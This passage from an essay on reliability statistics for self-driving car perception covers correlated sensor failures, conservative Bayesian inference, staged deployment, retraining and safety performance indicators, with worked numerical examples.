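*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) calculates how dependence between sensors affects the testing effort. The system takes a majority vote of three identical sensors, and the target is one error in ten million hours. The table gives the paper's results for correlations of 0, 0.0001 and 1. The other two rows apply the paper's model to further values.

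| Correlation between sensor errors | Error-free hours needed for each sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | about 570,000 |
| 0.6 | about 17 million |
| 1 | 19.2 million |

At a correlation of 0.6, using three sensors instead of one reduces the testing needed by only about a tenth. Even tiny correlations matter because the correlation, φ, is roughly the chance that one sensor errs when another has erred. If very reliable sensors erred independently, that chance would be almost zero, so even one in 100,000 is a huge increase. Berk and colleagues find that when each sensor meets the target by itself, a correlation of 0.00001 makes the voting system err about seven million times more often than it would with independent errors.

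The 40 hours also depend on a narrow definition of failing together. In the model, two errors are simultaneous only if they occur in the same sensor cycle, which lasts a twentieth of a second, but low sun can affect a sensor for several seconds. With intervals of five seconds, the same formula gives about 390 hours for independent sensors, and with intervals of one hour it gives about 10,000. The very short testing time therefore results partly from dividing time into such short intervals and assuming that errors in different intervals are independent.

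### Showing that channels are independent

Since so much depends on the correlation, testers would have to show that it is low. For the camera and lidar to fail together at most once in 100 million demands, the lidar can fail in at most one in 10,000 of the cases where the camera fails. By the 3/*p* rule, showing this takes about 30,000 camera failures in which the lidar worked. The camera fails once in 10,000 demands, so collecting that many failures takes about 300 million demands, the number that separate testing was meant to avoid.

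*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* derives the same result from the statistics of correlation coefficients. Even if the true correlation is zero, proving that it is small enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Berk and colleagues also expected that the problem would shift to showing that the correlation is low.

Testers could save time by looking for camera failures instead of waiting for them, for example by driving into low sun or searching old recordings for glare. This works well for discovering shared weaknesses but poorly for proving that none exist, because testers find the kinds of failure they think of, and the shared failures may be of another kind. Testers might also skip images of empty, apparently harmless roads, but some fatal crashes with driver-assistance systems began in situations that a person would not have considered critical.

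Berk and colleagues propose another method, which uses data from cars already on the road. It estimates sensor error rates from the pattern of agreement between sensors, without anyone labelling what was really there. The estimates are right if the method's model of the dependence between sensors is adequate. A simplified case with two sensors shows how much that condition matters. Suppose both detect the same 985 people, and each detects five more that the other misses. If the sensors are independent, the number of people both missed is about 5 × 5/985, which is practically none. But the counts would be the same if both sensors had also missed five people in wheelchairs.

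The remaining argument is that sensors with different physical principles must be nearly independent. In the 2018 paper, Berk and colleagues expect the dependence between them to be weak at most, and call for research to measure it. Their expectation is reasonable for errors caused by glare or reflections. But in this example "weak" has to mean about one shared failure in 10,000, and we cannot tell from general physics whether the rate is one in 10,000 or one in 100.

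### Adding justified confidence to the tests

Testing is seldom the only evidence. The chance that a system that passes meets its target also depends on how good the systems were before testing, so a 95 per cent confidence level does not make that chance 95 per cent. In an example from the 2017 paper by Berk and colleagues, one system in five meets the target, and a good system passes the test half the time. Of 1,000 systems, 100 good ones pass, along with about 40 of the 800 bad ones, so nearly 30 per cent of the systems that pass miss the target.

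Bayesian inference takes such earlier information into account. An assessor starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. The choice of prior can change the answer considerably. The 19.2 million hours in the table come from a standard prior meant to express ignorance, while another prior with the same purpose gives 30 million.

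Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London developed, avoids the need for a complete prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance 90 per cent confidence that a system will never fail in its service life. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that is consistent with this statement. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the system will never fail, and let *q* be its unknown failure rate if it can fail. After *n* hours without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next *m* hours is

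(1 − θ)(e^(−*qn*) − e^(−*q*(*n* + *m*))) / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−*qn*))

The method uses the value of *q* that makes this chance largest. If *q* is very high, the system would probably have failed already, and if *q* is very low, the system will probably survive the next period too, so the worst case lies in between. The table shows the results after 10,000 hours without a failure.

| Prior confidence that the system will never fail | Next 1,000 hours | Next 10,000 hours | Next 100,000 hours |
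|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 17% | 40% |
| None | No useful limit | No useful limit | No useful limit |

With no prior confidence, the method cannot rule out that a bad system has been lucky, however long it has run. If prior confidence is 90 per cent, a short record is enough for a useful prediction about a limited period. After 100,000 to 200,000 hours without a fatal accident, the average risk for the next hour falls below the German figure for human drivers, whereas the 3/*p* rule requires 7.5 to 15 million hours.

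The average includes the 90 per cent chance that the system never fails, so the actual risk may be much higher if that belief is mistaken. The same prior confidence reduces the number of tests needed only from 3/*p* to about 0.75/*p* for the stronger claim that, with 95 per cent probability, the failure rate itself is below *p*. Showing a failure rate below one in 100 million would still take about 75 million tests.

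The assessor also has to justify the 90 per cent. For a simple conventional system, proofs, reviews and the record of similar products can justify it. A learned pedestrian detector certainly misses people, so the assessor would have to argue instead that its misses never lead to a fatal accident in the complete car. That argument holds only if the misses are brief or another channel compensates for them, and relying on another channel brings back the question of independence. Assessors also have little experience of how often good data management has produced a detector that meets such a strict target. They can have stronger prior confidence in a simple guard that may be free of faults, but only for the hazards it covers.

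### Deploying in stages

If a safe record supports a prediction about a limited period, a manufacturer can expand its fleet step by step. It might begin with a few cars and human safety drivers, and let each later stage last no longer than the whole record so far. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident beforehand that the system cannot fail, and it then runs for 10,000 hours without failure, the risk of a failure in the next 10,000 hours is at most 2.6 per cent. If none occurs, the same limit applies to the following 20,000 hours. Ten doublings would bring the total to about ten million hours. The risk over all stages together cannot exceed 10 per cent, because the assessor initially saw only a 10 per cent chance that the system could fail at all.

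A failure at any stage refutes the original belief, so the manufacturer would have to stop and reassess the system. Other road users bear the risk in the meantime. At the German rate, human drivers would have a 0.2 to 0.4 per cent chance of causing a death in 10,000 hours, well below the 2.6 per cent that the method cannot rule out. A cautious manufacturer would therefore keep the early stages much shorter or rely on safety drivers for longer.

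Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, has warned that self-driving cars face a heavy tail of surprises. Most kinds of surprise are extremely rare, but there are so many kinds that cars keep meeting new ones. Suppose there are 100,000 dangerous kinds, each occurring once in a billion hours. A car meets one of them every 10,000 hours on average. If developers correct each kind after it causes a failure, a thousand corrections eliminate only 1 per cent of the kinds. A long record of safe driving followed by prompt corrections may therefore provide little evidence about the surprises still to come.

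Supporters of staged deployment can reply that the calculation does not require cars to have met every hazard. The rate *q* covers all hazards together, including kinds nobody has imagined, so 100,000 rare hazards affect the result in the same way as one common hazard with the same total rate. This is a good answer as long as the system stays the same and the next stage resembles the earlier ones. But manufacturers usually expand into new cities and correct the software between stages. Koopman's warning then remains serious, because the earlier hours no longer come from the system and surroundings that the prediction is about.

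### Retraining and new surroundings

Test results apply only to the version of a system that was tested, and retraining produces a new version. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that changing one line of planning code after 30 billion miles of testing would mean starting the tests again. Even for the less strict target of one failure in ten million hours, a company that retrained every month would need 30 million failure-free hours each month, which would take about 42,000 cars driving nonstop.

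One proposal for testing perception software is to replay recorded drives through each new version. This avoids repeating the drives, and it works because a car's own decisions have only a small effect on what its sensors record. Recordings become less useful with repeated use, because when developers correct the mistakes a recording reveals, the next version does better on that recording than on the road. Some recordings therefore have to stay hidden from the developers. Planning software is harder to test this way because other drivers react to what it does. Simulators can imitate those reactions, but a simulator that predicted accidents correctly for the old planner may not model how an odd new manoeuvre confuses people.

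Engineers can keep some of the old evidence by comparing versions. The new detector can fail only where the old one failed or where the two give different answers, so

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version failed) + P(the versions differ)

People only need to label the images on which the two versions disagree. If the versions differ on 30 of 30,000 images, people can inspect those 30 and judge which version was right. This greatly reduces the labelling work, but not the number of images needed to find very rare differences.

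A component's failure rate can change with its surroundings even when its software stays the same. Suppose a detector fails once in 100,000 demands in normal weather and once in 1,000 in snow. It will fail about six times in 100,000 demands in a region where it snows 5 per cent of the time, and about 21 times in a city where it snows 20 per cent of the time. Berk and colleagues therefore divide the test hours in proportion to the weather in the region where the cars will drive. But 30,000 failure-free tests with 5 per cent snow include only 1,500 in snow, which by themselves support a claim no better than one failure in 500 demands in snow.

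### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for manufacturers to keep checking the safety case after cars go into service. They do this with safety performance indicators, which are early-warning measurements that are each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If an indicator passes its threshold, it means that the claim is probably false or that conditions have changed.

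For example, the safety case might include the claim that the car detects pedestrians at a distance of at least 30 metres in all but one of 10,000 encounters. The car can record every person it first detects at a shorter distance, unless the person was hidden until then. If this happens five times in 10,000 encounters, engineers have to find out why, even if nobody was hurt. The cause might be a bad update or a new type of electric scooter. The manufacturer may then restrict where the cars drive until it corrects the problem.

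Such events are useful because they are much more common than accidents. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 hours a week. If an indicator normally records one event per 1,000 hours, engineers expect 100 a week and would notice a rise to 200 almost immediately. An accident that happens once in ten million hours would occur about once every two years, so its rate could double without anyone noticing for many years. Indicators can also track each channel separately and record how often the camera and lidar disagree.

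The weakness of such measures is that frequent events may not predict rare accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues criticize disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes over to prevent an accident, on these grounds. They doubt that near-accidents predict accidents in the rare and difficult cases that matter most. A fleet could halve its late detections by improving in ordinary traffic and still be just as dangerous to the kinds of people it seldom encounters.

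An indicator also depends on some part of the car, or some person, noticing the event. If the camera detects the man in the wheelchair late, the car can record that. If no channel detects him and he gets out of the way in time, the car records no event. Manufacturers can look for such cases by having people review random recordings, but this again requires labelling large numbers of images. Indicators can expose a false claim much sooner than accident statistics would, but because they can miss events, good readings cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours.
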